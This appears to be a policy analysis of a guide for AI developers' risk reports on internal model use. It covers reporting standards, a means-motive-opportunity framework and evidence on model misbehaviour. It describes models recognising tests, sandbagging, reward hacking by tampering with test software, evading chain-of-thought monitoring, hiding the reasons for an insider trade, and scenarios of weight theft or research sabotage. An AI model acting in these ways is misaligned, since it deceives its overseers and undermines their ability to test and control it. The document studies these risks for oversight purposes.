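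*Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, divides information about biological evaluations among three audiences. The public can see results on public benchmarks and the limitations of a study. Trusted networks also get detailed methods and a full description of the threat, while specific weaknesses of a model stay private. The IAPS scheme has no middle group, so outside biologists would see only the public summary, even though they may be the most likely to find a mistake in a biological evaluation.

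### STREAM and what it found missing

Even complete reports are hard to compare if each company describes its tests differently. For chemical and biological risks, the guide refers developers to STREAM, a standard for reporting the results of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developed it with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It has 28 criteria, some of which are alternatives to each other, in six groups:

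- the threat that the test is relevant to;
- how the test's designers built and scored it;
- how the testers drew out the model's abilities;
- how well the model performed;
- how well human experts, or some other point of comparison, performed;
- how the company interpreted the results.

For each criterion, a report earns one point, half a point or nothing. For example, it earns half a point for stating the number of questions the model had to answer. If these came from a longer test, it earns the full point only if it also gives that test's length and explains how the testers chose the questions.

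STREAM grades the reporting, so a high grade does not mean that the model is safe. A developer can get full marks for describing a badly designed test, as long as readers have enough information to see what is wrong with it. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and include that body's statement in the report. Information in other documents doesn't count, so a developer that relies on an old study in a quarterly report would have to copy the important details into the report.

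Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published in spring 2025, before the standard existed. For 16 of 23 criteria, at least one report followed STREAM's recommendation at least in part, and for eight of these at least one followed it in full. Most evaluations fell well short of the best practice found across the three reports. The best-documented evaluation in the Gemini report met only 5 of 19 applicable criteria in full or in part, compared with 11 of 23 in Anthropic's report and 11 of 20 for one of OpenAI's tests.

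None of the reports met the other seven criteria. They gave no sample questions, did not fully describe how the testers drew out the models' abilities, and did not specify what evidence would have changed their conclusions. The last omission is the most serious for internal use, because it is hard for anyone else to tell when a developer's safety case no longer holds if the developer has never written down what would change its mind.

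Reed and colleagues also show how the choice of test format can hide progress. OpenAI tested o3 on virology questions with one correct option each, and it scored 59%, the same as the earlier model o1. SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran both models on a harder version that required them to identify every correct option, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. A developer with only the first result could have argued that its new internal model was no better at virology than the one already on sale. OpenAI's report named the format, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method, but readers could not tell how much the format mattered.

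The comparison covers only three reports, all on models that are now old and from companies that were already among the most open about such tests. Reed and colleagues thought reports had become more detailed over time, so practice may have improved since. Grading also involved judgement, and they acknowledged that reasonable people could disagree with some of their marks.

A bigger limitation for reports on internal use is that STREAM covers only chemical and biological benchmarks. McCaslin and colleagues expect it to be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity or to AI systems that improve themselves. That is plausible for tests that produce a score, but STREAM would be harder to extend to much of the other evidence in the guide, such as how closely a company watches its own staff, because companies organise this in different ways.

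### Expanded access is missing from the scope test

Delaney and colleagues count expanded access to a released model as internal use, but they leave it out of their list of what brings a system into scope.

Suppose that Calder gives the model it already sells access to its training systems, with permission to change code and launch large training runs. The model meets none of the three conditions, because it is no more capable than the public version, still refuses harmful requests and went through the same training. But it could now sabotage the company's next model, which no customer's copy could do, so it meets the general test of posing a higher risk than anything Calder has released. A careful developer would apply the general test, but one that treated the list of conditions as complete would stop at the first question. It would never reach the question about the safety case, where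 the model's greater opportunity to cause harm would have required an update.

The other frameworks treat access more explicitly. The European Commission includes user access and "affordances" (what a model can do in its surroundings) among the possible trigger points for quick evaluations. Under METR's example framework, the developer runs such evaluations before giving a model to new teams, granting it new tools or using it to run significant internal operations.

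Simply adding expanded access to the guide's list would cover almost every internal coding agent, since nearly all of them have more access than a public chatbot. If each new permission required a full report within 14 days, safety teams would have little time for other work. METR's approach suggests a workable compromise. Any significant expansion of access would prompt a quick internal check, and a few kinds would always bring the system into scope. These could include permission to change training code, reach model weights or alter the monitoring meant to catch misbehaviour by the model. A large increase in the number of staff with access to an internal model should also count, since it gives more people an opportunity to misuse it.

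### The report may arrive after use has begun

Delaney and colleagues want a developer that deploys a substantially riskier model internally to "argue why the model is safe to deploy". This seems to call for an argument before deployment, but the timetable allows 14 days for the update and doesn't specify when they begin. If they begin with first use, the regulator may read the argument two weeks after staff started relying on the model.

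For Mythos Preview, a deadline counted from 24 February would have fallen on 10 March, four weeks before Anthropic published the system card. Following the guide would therefore have been an improvement, but the regulator would still have had no report for the first two weeks, when the developer had the least experience of how the model behaved in ordinary work.

The delay is defensible because a developer can assess a model before use and write up the assessment afterwards, and a report written after two weeks can include what staff have seen. Anthropic's 24-hour review did not reveal the reckless behaviour that staff later observed, so a report completed on the first day would have missed it too. But the guide's timetable does not require the developer to finish its assessment before use begins. In their 2025 primer, Stix and colleagues had recommended a stricter order, in which developers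 test for scheming, where a model hides its real aims, and put suitable safeguards in place before using a model internally.

The European Code also leaves this gap. The European Commission's text requires a provider that deliberately changes a model to finish the updated Model Report before the changed version goes on the market. If the changed version is used only inside the company, the update is due within "a reasonable amount of time".

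For products, however, the Code allows a provider to send the full Model Report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The provider must still supply an interim report without delay, including its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. This procedure could be a useful model for internal reporting. Before first using a model internally, developers would send the regulator a few pages with the main safety argument, the tests so far and the number of people who will have access. They would follow with the full report within 14 days.

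Regulators would also benefit from earlier warning. In METR's outline, the developer reports each quarter what it expects of its models over the next three months, including whether progress might be at least twice as fast as in the past year. A regulator with that forecast could arrange for specialists to be available when a new model's safety case arrived.

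## How means, motive and opportunity organise the evidence

Once a report is due, the developer has to arrange very different kinds of evidence, from benchmark scores to counts of staff with access. Delaney and colleagues sort it by three factors:

- Means: the capability to cause a given harm, including the capability to do it unnoticed.
- Motive: the inclination to cause harm.
- Opportunity: the chance to cause harm undetected, given access controls, monitoring and other safeguards.

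The developer covers means, motive and opportunity separately for models that act on their own and for human insiders, so the guide's main table has six cells. For a model, benchmark scores go under means, its behaviour when it seems to be unwatched goes under motive, and its permissions go under opportunity. For human insiders, how much the model helps them goes under means, how the company vets them goes under motive, and what they can access goes under opportunity.

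### Where the three factors come from

Detectives use the same three factors to narrow down a list of suspects. They know that a crime has happened, so somebody must have had the ability, the reason and the chance to commit it. Motive matters less in court. In common-law countries, prosecutors generally have to prove that the accused intended the act, but they don't have to prove why, although evidence of a motive can make the charge more believable.

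*The behaviour change wheel* (Michie, van Stralen and West, 2011) wrongly states that US criminal law requires proof of means, motive and opportunity. Its version of the triad is still useful because it was meant to explain what makes people act at all, so that health services could change habits such as smoking. The paper combines the legal triad with the conclusions of a 1991 meeting of behavioural theorists, who held that a deliberate act requires the necessary skills, a strong intention and surroundings that do not make it impossible. In the resulting model, capability and opportunity also influence motivation, and acting can change all three.

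Computer security researchers wanted to anticipate crimes instead of solving them. Schultz (2002), in *A framework for understanding and predicting insider attacks*, looked for warning signs such as preparatory behaviour, patterns of computer use, remarks and personality traits. Nurse, Buckley and colleagues, in *Understanding Insider Threat*, later found that the field still lacked a unifying framework for describing such attacks. Means, motive and opportunity became one common way to organise the subject. Bridgeman (2021), in *A Survey of Methods for Detecting Intentional Insider Threats Against Digital Systems*, a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, writes that motive, opportunity and capability enable an insider threat. Her examples of the most dangerous kind of insider include a system administrator who has little supervision and sole responsibility for critical duties.

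Britain's National Protective Security Authority, which advises on threats from staff, also treats capability, opportunity and motivation as necessary for harmful behaviour, according to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026).

Several writers have since applied ideas about human insiders to AI. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, define an insider as a person who betrays trust through potentially harmful behaviour, and argue that the definition works for AI if "entity" replaces "person". Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, urge the US government to monitor AI models in sensitive posts much as it monitors staff with security clearances. *AM-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for misbehaviour by AI agents, includes "perceived opportunity" as a factor and treats it as the same for people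 and agents. Delaney and colleagues credit their three-factor model to work by METR that was still forthcoming when they wrote.

A detective can assume that somebody had the means, motive and opportunity because the crime has already happened, but a developer writing a safety case is considering harms that have not happened yet and has to argue that nobody has all three.

### How one strong argument can support safety

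If harm requires means, motive and opportunity, it cannot be more likely than the least likely of the three. A model that cannot find security flaws will not carry out a sophisticated cyberattack, whatever its motives or access. Strong evidence against any one factor therefore supports the claim that the model is safe to use.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* examines the "RobotCorp" safety case, which assumes that the AI is misaligned, meaning it has goals its developers did not intend. The case argues that monitoring and controls would catch any harmful action, or that the organisation could recover from it. It barely addresses motive, although some of the dangers might never arise if the AI had no motive to cause them. Delaney and colleagues want developers to argue from all three of means, motive and opportunity, so that the safety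 case still holds if new evidence undermines one of them.

One weak point in the guide's version of this logic is the word "undetected" in the definition of opportunity. An agent might copy a model's weights to an outside server before an engineer reads the alert. The company would have detected the theft, so the agent would have had no opportunity by the guide's definition, even though it had already taken the weights. Delaney and colleagues use a better test elsewhere, when they describe safeguards that detect harmful actions "before they succeed".

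All three factors also have to concern the same harm. The guide describes three harms (sabotage of AI research, catastrophic misuse and theft of weights), but its table has no column for them. A company could list strong protection for its weights under opportunity and give the impression that it had also dealt with sabotage, which doesn't require access to the weights. With two sources of harm, three harms and three factors, a complete safety case has to cover 18 combinations, but the table has only six cells, so readers can miss the combinations left out.

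### An illustrative calculation

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a developer wants to know how likely its new model is to sabotage a training run over the next three months. It estimates a 0.9 chance that the model is capable of this, a 0.02 chance that it is inclined to do so, and a 0.1 chance that the safeguards would let it succeed. Multiplying these gives 0.0018, or about 1 in 560.

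Suppose also that the developer got the last figure by testing its safeguards against an older model. The new model is better at writing code that looks harmless, so the safeguards would fail half the time. This raises the last figure to 0.5 and the product to 0.009, or about 1 in 110. The risk is now five times as high, although the safeguards and the figures for means and motive are the same.

The mistake was to treat the three chances as if they were independent. The correct formula is:

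P(harm) = P(means) × P(motive, given means) × P(opportunity, given means and motive)

The developer therefore needs to know how often the safeguards would fail against a model that is both able and inclined to beat them. The average failure rate across all cases can be very misleading. In the example, the model is both able and inclined in only 1.8% of cases. If the safeguards failed in half of those cases and in about 9% of the others, the overall failure rate would still be 0.1. Putting 0.1 in the table's opportunity cell would be accurate as an average, but multiplying the three cells would then understate the risk by a factor of five.

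The factors are likely to be linked. Bridgeman notes that insiders need more technical skill to get past good controls, and that those who know how detection works can adapt to avoid it. Delaney and colleagues recognise the same problem with models. They expect arguments from opportunity to become much harder to sustain once models are better than people at software engineering and cybersecurity. Their definitions also overlap, because means includes acting unnoticed and opportunity includes the chance to act undetected. A better monitoring system would therefore change the entries in both cells.

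Access can also increase capability. Martin and Mercer propose six variables for comparing human and AI insiders, and acknowledge that these are "not wholly independent". For instance, an insider's competence may grow with extensive access or with help from an outside group. Michie and colleagues suggest that opportunity can also affect motivation. A model that behaves well when it appears to be under observation may behave differently when it appears to be alone. Its behaviour then depends on the opportunity it perceives, which may differ from the one it has. A model may misbehave and get caught because it wrongly treats itself as unobserved. It may also pass up a real chance to do harm if it wrongly treats itself as watched, and its developer may then attribute the good behaviour to a lack of motive.

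Listing models and people in two separate rows can hide links between them. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* points out that people and AI can cause harm together, whether or not the people realise what they are doing. For example, a model with no access to the weights might persuade an engineer to copy them. The model would supply the motive and the engineer would have the opportunity, so a report that assessed each separately could find both safe. Delaney and colleagues cover part of this, because they count a model's help as part of a human insider's means and its ability to persuade as part of the model's own means.

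Developers could write each cell as an answer to a conditional question, without putting numbers on everything. Precise figures for motive would probably be spurious, but under opportunity developers could report how often the safeguards stopped a model that was trying to defeat them, how capable that model was and how much access it had. Delaney and colleagues recommend tests of this kind, but their table lists them next to general descriptions of monitoring and permissions, which answer a different question.

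### How each argument ages

Delaney and colleagues expect arguments from means to weaken first, because models keep becoming more capable. In the example, losing this argument would raise the chance of harm only slightly. If the developer became certain that its model could sabotage a training run, the figure for means would rise from 0.9 to 1, and the chance of harm from 0.0018 to 0.002.

Arguments from opportunity hold only while the safeguards work, and safeguards can fail in unforeseen ways. Delaney and colleagues therefore consider these arguments strongest when the developer regularly tests its safeguards by attacking them. Bridgeman's observation about skill implies that the attacker in these tests must improve as fast as the model in use. A quarterly test that uses last year's model as the attacker would provide little evidence that the safeguards can stop the current one.

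Delaney and colleagues think motive will probably matter most in the long run. Very capable models with access to most of a company's systems may have both the means and the opportunity to cause harm, and the company could then rely only on their lack of motive. They call controls alone "a fragile defense" against a powerful misaligned model.

Of the three factors, developers are worst at measuring motive. Delaney and colleagues concede that models sometimes fake good behaviour. Much can depend on this evidence. In the example, if the developer gave its model no credit for good intentions and set motive to 1, as the RobotCorp case in effect does, the chance of harm would be 0.09 with the original safeguards and 0.45 with the weaker ones.

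| Assumption | Means | Motive | Opportunity | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards work as well as in earlier tests | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.0018 |
| Greater capability defeats safeguards more often | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.009 |
| Model is certainly misaligned, safeguards work as tested | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Model is certainly misaligned, safeguards fail more often | 0.9 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.45 |

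The evidence about motive lowers the risk estimate 50-fold, far more than the evidence about means and opportunity combined. A regulator would want to know whether a few weeks of behavioural tests can justify so large a reduction. Until measurement improves, developers should report their conclusion both with and without the argument from motive, so that readers can see how much depends on it.

The prediction about motive fits human insiders less well. A developer can retrain a model with bad tendencies, and Martin and Mercer think that with enough resources it might be possible to evaluate a language model in a day, far faster than anyone could assess a person's trustworthiness. Employees also each have their own motives. If one employee in a thousand would steal a model given the chance, and 500 employees have access, there is a 39% chance that at least one of them would. Better vetting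 would lower that figure, but so would giving fewer people access, and a company has more control over that.

### Marginal risk and the rising baseline

A safety case also needs a standard for how much risk is acceptable. Delaney and colleagues want the developer to argue that its internal use adds no meaningful marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what publicly available AI systems and other tools already pose. They say Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy frames risk thresholds in the same way.

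There is good reason to use this test, because an employee who wants to make a biological weapon gains little from an internal model if a public one gives equally good advice. The test also focuses attention on the features that set internal use apart. Comparisons are also easier than absolute estimates. A developer can give two groups the same laboratory task, one with the internal model and one with a public model, and compare the results, but nobody can run a similar experiment to find the total probability of an attack.

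However, the public baseline keeps rising, partly because developers release their internal models. Suppose that public AI systems create a 1% annual chance of some catastrophe, and that a developer considers an extra 0.2 percentage points acceptable. Its next internal model adds that much. The developer then releases the model, and the risk stays at 1.2%, which becomes the baseline for the next one. After five such models, the annual risk has doubled to 2%, although the developer truthfully reported each time that the latest model added only 0.2 points. As a share of the baseline, the increase even fell, from a fifth for the first model to a ninth for the fifth.

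The same thing can happen between companies. If one company releases a dangerous model, its competitors' internal models add less to the public risk and become easier to justify. This standard is also looser than the guide's test for whether a system is in scope, which compares the system only with the developer's own public products. A company behind its competitors might have to report on a model but find it easy to defend, because another company already sells a more dangerous one.

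Governments need to know the overall level of risk, which reports written only in terms of marginal risk would not show. They need this even if, as a developer could fairly argue, the developer controls only what it adds and the overall level is a matter for governments. The European Code of Practice may also require more than an account of marginal risk. Delaney and colleagues quote it as requiring a justification for why "the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable", and a model that adds little to what is already available can still pose an unacceptable risk.

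The objection that internal models add little risk beyond public ones applies mainly to misuse, where outsiders can already do much of what an insider can. A public chatbot cannot rewrite a company's training code, so the internal model adds almost all of the risk that the next model will be sabotaged. Theft of an internal model's weights matters more if the model is far ahead of anything public, and less if an equally good model is free to download.

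One solution would be to use two baselines. The developer would compare its internal model with the systems that are public today and with those that were public when it wrote its first report. In the example, the fifth report would then give an increase of 0.2 percentage points over the current baseline and one percentage point over the original one.

### Whether "motive" is the right word for a model

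Much of the behaviour that worries developers does not appear to come from a wish to do harm, which is what "motive" suggests to most readers. When early versions of Mythos Preview took reckless measures, they were generally trying to finish a user's task. Martin and Mercer describe a similar case, in which a language model traded shares on an inside tip, although its instructions indicated that management disapproved of insider trading. It then hid the real reason for the trade when it reported to its manager. They do not think the model meant to deceive in the way a person would. Its goal was to make money, and management's disapproval did not affect how it pursued that goal.

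Delaney and colleagues restrict their guide to "intentional or goal-directed risks", and under motive they ask whether the model is inclined to cause harm. The trading model traded competently, so its failure was not a lack of ability, but a developer could argue that it was inclined only to do its job. A developer who took "motive" literally might leave such behaviour out of the report or describe it as a harmless quirk.

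Motive can simply mean a measurable tendency, such as how often a model takes a harmful action when it is able to and has the chance. Michie and colleagues define motivation this broadly even for people, including habits and emotional responses as well as conscious decisions. The guide's list of evidence fits this reading because it includes reward hacking, which requires no ill will. In reward hacking, a model earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend, for example by writing code that passes the tests but does not work.

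Insider-risk programmes for people already cover harm without malice. Pistillo and colleagues point out that official US definitions include insiders who do damage unwittingly or who believe they are doing the right thing. Harm without malice is also more common. In a 2020 IBM survey of 204 organisations, cited by Bridgeman, negligence accounted for 63% of insider incidents and criminal insiders for 23%. Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing models for their "capabilities and propensities", and "propensity" would be a better heading than "motive" in a report on models, because a developer could answer "motive" by saying that the model has good intentions, which would not rule out harm.

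Measuring a model's tendency to misbehave has its own limits. Pistillo and colleagues caution that a model that misbehaves in artificial tests will not necessarily misbehave in ordinary use. The frequency of misbehaviour in tests is also of little help in predicting how the model will behave in situations the tests did not include. To predict that, a developer needs some idea of why the model behaves as it does, which is close to the question of motive.

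The explanation also affects what the developer should do next. Suppose a coding agent switches off a security check in 2% of test runs. If it does so because the check slows down its task, the developer could try clearer instructions, further training and tighter permissions. If it does so to conceal sabotage, the developer has to re-examine all the agent's other work. A report should therefore separate how often the behaviour occurred from what the developer believes caused it, because the developer is far more likely to be wrong about the cause.

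## What to record about models that act against their developer's intentions

Delaney and colleagues list more than 30 kinds of evidence about models that act on their own, grouped under means, motive and opportunity. Nearly all of it can be misleading, so a developer has to explain how it obtained each result.

### What the model is able to do

As evidence of a model's means, Delaney and colleagues want scores on difficult general tests, such as the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, and on tests of software engineering and AI research. PaperBench, for example, requires a model to reproduce published machine-learning papers from scratch. They consider these long tasks the most relevant because staff mostly use internal models as agents, not to answer single questions.

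A low score may understate a model's ability. The model may have underperformed deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging, or the testers may have given it poor tools. Further training or better tools may also have made it more capable since the test.

High scores can mislead too, because test questions taken from public sources may have leaked into the training data. Once models get almost everything right, a benchmark can no longer show whether a new model is more dangerous than the last. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached that point on all of Anthropic's cyber evaluations by February 2026.

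Some abilities matter specifically for misbehaviour. Delaney and colleagues want reports to cover how well the model can covertly exploit privileged access to computer systems and how well it can change people's minds, especially about safety decisions. They also want experts' opinions on how useful the model would be for dangerous tasks, since test scores measure only part of this.

### How much of the developer's own research the model does

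Public benchmarks may not show what a model can do with a company's own code and computers. Delaney and colleagues therefore borrow several measures from Chan and colleagues, who proposed 14 metrics to track how far AI has automated AI research and whether human oversight is keeping up. The table lists six measures that the guide uses or adapts.

| What the developer records | What it could show | How it can mislead |
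|---|---|---|
| Share of real engineering tasks that the model can complete in the company's code | Ability in the place where the model could do harm | Depends on how the company counts tasks and how much human help it allows |
| Results of AI alone, people alone and mixed teams on the same tasks | Whether people still improve the work | Depends on the choice of tasks and the skill of the people |
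| Staff surveys on how much AI speeds up their work | Gains by team and type of work | Staff may misjudge their own productivity, and wording affects the answers |
| Computing power spent on experiments that AI designed, compared with those that people designed | How much research the company has handed over | Many experiments are joint work |
| Spending on AI models for research, compared with researchers' salaries | Replacement of labour by machines | Changes in computing prices and wages also affect it |
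| Yearly fall in the computing power needed to reach a fixed test score | The pace of progress | Does not separate AI's contribution from other causes, such as better data |

Some of these figures measure use more than ability. If Calder, the invented company in the example timetable, kept its best model out of research, AI would account for almost none of its experiments, but the model might still be able to sabotage them. A low figure for spending or computing power is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the means to cause harm. The share of real tasks the model can complete is more informative.

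Companies have started to publish figures on how much of their development work AI does. Anthropic rated Claude as "leading" 26% of its research and development work in August 2026 and at least collaborating on more than 90% (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*). "Leading" means that the model completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the work. But in its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic said its measures did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development. It described the model as far from able to replace its researchers and engineers.

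Chan and colleagues point out that one task that still needs people, such as setting the direction of research, can hold up all the others. If AI later took over that task, progress could speed up dramatically while the automation percentages barely changed. Developers should therefore name the tasks that still depend on people as well as reporting the percentages, because a regulator that watched only the percentages could miss the most important change.

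Outsiders would struggle to verify these figures because the companies collect them. Chan and colleagues warn that a company might understate automation for fear of government intervention. It is also unclear what a high figure would lead to. Bodkin and colleagues found that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had proposed a level at which such metrics would trigger limits on their research.

### Whether the model can recognise a test

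Delaney and colleagues list evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use, under "means". A model with this ability could behave well in tests and badly elsewhere.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They collected 746 records of AI models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They showed each record to a model and asked it up to five questions about whether the record came from a test. For each model, they chose the questions that best brought out its ability.

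The main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition would score 1. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest model scored highest among its models.

Needham and colleagues reported scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for records of agents in an earlier benchmark from 2025. The difference between 0.83 and 0.89 does not measure a year's progress, because the two studies used different records and questions. Li and colleagues found that using the same questions for every model could lower a score by up to 0.08, while the gap between their best and worst models was only 0.13. A developer that reports a low score should therefore show that it tried hard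 to bring out the ability.

Models can have a high AUROC and still mistake real work for tests. In one part of the study, six models judged real coding sessions and labelled them as tests in about half of their answers. AUROC does not capture this error because it depends only on whether tests get higher ratings than real use.

The method has other weaknesses. Asking a model about tests may make it more likely to suspect one. The model might also answer dishonestly, and the public records that Li and colleagues used may not resemble the work inside a given company.

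Their study also measures what models can do when asked. To measure what models do unprompted, researchers often count how many times a model mentions tests in its written reasoning. Li and colleagues cite two examples from 2025. In some of Apollo Research's tests for scheming, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote about being tested in up to a third of runs. During Claude Sonnet 4.5's training, the share of such remarks in Anthropic's tests rose from 20% to 80%.

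Such counts are lower bounds, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. They also depend on the scoring rule. The rule in *Value Leakage* (2026) includes hedged remarks such as "this might be a test" and comments about a simulated environment. A stricter rule would give a lower figure for the same records, so a risk report should state its scoring rule.

The newest models appear to recognise tests more often. OpenAI saw more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the system card. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, his review of Google's safety documents, he calls the new Gemini model's awareness of being tested "much higher" but finds mixed evidence on how much this affects the results.

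### Whether people can follow the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act or answer. This gives monitors a chance to spot a harmful plan early. Delaney and colleagues want developers to report how much of a model's reasoning is in readable language, whether it reflects what produces the model's answers, and whether the model can hide information in ordinary-looking text. They also ask whether training has made the reasoning less revealing. This can happen by accident, and may have happened at Anthropic.

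*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) separates two properties that a developer could measure. Legibility is whether a person can read and follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the chain of thought includes all the reasoning the model needed to reach its final output. A model could do well on both and still give a false account of why it acted, so developers need to test for that separately. If a harmful action is simple enough to need no reasoning, the chain of thought may contain no trace of it.

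Reports should cover how readable a model's reasoning is both in ordinary work and when the model deliberately tries to conceal it, because the two can differ. In Mowshowitz's account, Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning is readable by default, but the model can often defeat monitoring of it when it has a reason to. Evading monitoring makes the model worse at hard tasks, which is reassuring as long as serious sabotage is hard. GPT-6.2 Astra evaded this kind of monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests.

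### How the model behaves when it appears to be unobserved

The most direct evidence of motive comes from "honeypot" tests, in which a model appears to have an unmonitored chance to act against its developer's interests. Delaney and colleagues also suggest testing models in unfamiliar situations, under conflicting instructions and during long periods of independent work.

A developer learns something important if a model misbehaves in a honeypot, but good behaviour is harder to interpret because the model may have recognised the test. Mowshowitz quotes reasoning in which Gemini 4 Argon rejected a plan to tamper with a compiler, a program that turns code into working software. If it went ahead, the model wrote, "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". The model behaved well, but its reason for doing so would not apply if it had seen no sign of researchers.

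A calculation with invented numbers shows how much it can matter whether a model recognises honeypots. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model is inclined to cause harm. Such a model would misbehave in half of the honeypots it didn't recognise and in none of those it did, while a harmless model would always behave well. The developer runs 20 honeypots, and the model passes all of them.

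Passing all 20 honeypots is very strong evidence that a model is not inclined to cause harm if it cannot recognise any of them as tests. A harmful model that misbehaves in half of the tests it doesn't recognise would have only about a one-in-a-million chance of passing them all. But if it recognises 90% of honeypots and behaves well in those, it will misbehave in only 5% of them on average, and its chance of passing all 20 rises to 0.95²⁰, or 36%. The developer should then lower its estimate that the model is inclined to cause harm only from 10% to about 4%. Running more honeypots would help only if the model failed to recognise some of them, and tests built in the same way probably share the features that let the model recognise them.

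Recognising a test can also make models behave worse, although the calculation assumes it makes them behave better. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study that the OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen published on 3 November. They tested whether six models respected warnings, then compared the results with behaviour in similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

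In 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, depending on the model, the models wrote that they were being evaluated, compared with only 4.6% to 23.5% of cases of real use. Their success seems to have depended more on what they thought was being tested than on whether they recognised the test. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they inferred that they should resist malicious instructions planted in their material, presumably because they mistook the warnings for an attack.

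Hsu and Arnesen acknowledged that their match between tests and real cases was approximate and that six models were a small sample. The comparison between the two inferences is also weak in one respect, because some warnings may have looked more like an attack than others, and those cases may have been harder whatever the model inferred. Still, the study is a good reason not to correct for test recognition by assuming that real behaviour is worse.

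Li and colleagues recommend publishing scores for how well models recognise tests alongside safety results. A risk report should also describe how the models interpreted the purpose of each test, and give separate results for runs in which a model mentioned being tested. Developers can compare these results with logs of internal use, which outsiders do not have. But logs cannot replace honeypots, because ordinary work may offer few chances to do serious harm.

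### Model internals, reward hacking and logs of misbehaviour

Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, may reveal that a model has recognised a test even when its output doesn't mention it. Li and colleagues cite work in which researchers found signals of test recognition inside Llama 3.3 70B, a model whose weights are public. Other teams changed models' safety-relevant behaviour by strengthening or removing such signals. A developer could repeat its honeypots with the signal suppressed and report whether misbehaviour increased. If nothing changed, the developer would still have to show that it had removed the recognition.

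Delaney and colleagues also want the report to include the results of searches for internal signs of deception, both in designed tests and in real episodes of misbehaviour. These signs only correlate with deception, and one that appears when a model deceives might also appear when it reads a story about deception, so the report should include how often the sign is wrong. Outside researchers have difficulty confirming these results because they generally cannot examine the internals of a company's private model.

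Reward hacking is easier to observe. Delaney and colleagues ask for documented cases, such as a model tampering with the software that tests its code. To interpret a count of these cases, readers also need to know how many tasks offered a shortcut and how the developer looked for cheating. A developer that relied only on automated tests would miss solutions that exploit those tests. A falling count could mean that training has worked or that the model has become better at hiding its shortcuts.

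For misbehaviour during internal use, Delaney and colleagues want a "deliberately low" threshold. The log should include attempts at unauthorised actions, the acquisition of unexpected resources and any odd behaviour that deserves investigation, even if no harm resulted. Chan and colleagues propose something similar for attempts to subvert research. For each incident, the company would record:

- what the model attempted, and when;
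- which model it was, what task it was doing and how independently it was working;
- how the company detected the attempt;
- how much damage it caused, or could have caused if it had succeeded;
- why it happened, and how far the behaviour seems to have been directed at a goal.

If the threshold for recording incidents is low, a company that monitors closely may record 40 while a careless competitor records two and looks safer. The number of incidents also grows as staff use models more. Developers should therefore report incidents as a rate, for example per million actions, and note any changes in monitoring. Even then, the log will leave out attempts that nobody noticed.

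Delaney and colleagues also count serious misbehaviour by another company's model as evidence, since the causes may not be specific to that company's training. They want the developer to explain why it does not expect the same problem in its own models. Incidents can change a company's view of the risk. In its September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

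### What the model may do and who checks its work

Evidence on opportunity starts with what the developer uses its models for. Delaney and colleagues are most interested in high-stakes decisions, such as approving a training run, allocating computing power or deploying a model. AI can influence these decisions without formally making them. Chan and colleagues suggest asking staff at each such decision whether AI proposed the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that people adopted largely unchanged. Staff may understate AI's role to protect their reputations.

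The developer should also list what its models may do, such as change production code, launch training runs or open sensitive data, and which actions need human approval. Delaney and colleagues also ask whether a model can expand its own access. Chan and colleagues caution that written permissions may differ from practice, because managers grant exceptions easily or approve requests without much thought. A developer could test this by reporting how many exceptions it granted and how often people refused requests.

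The share of AI-written code that enters production without human review is another indicator, but "review" can mean anything from a quick glance to a detailed audit. Bodkin and colleagues studied leading open-source AI projects and found that human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line of code as output increased. Private companies may differ, although Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

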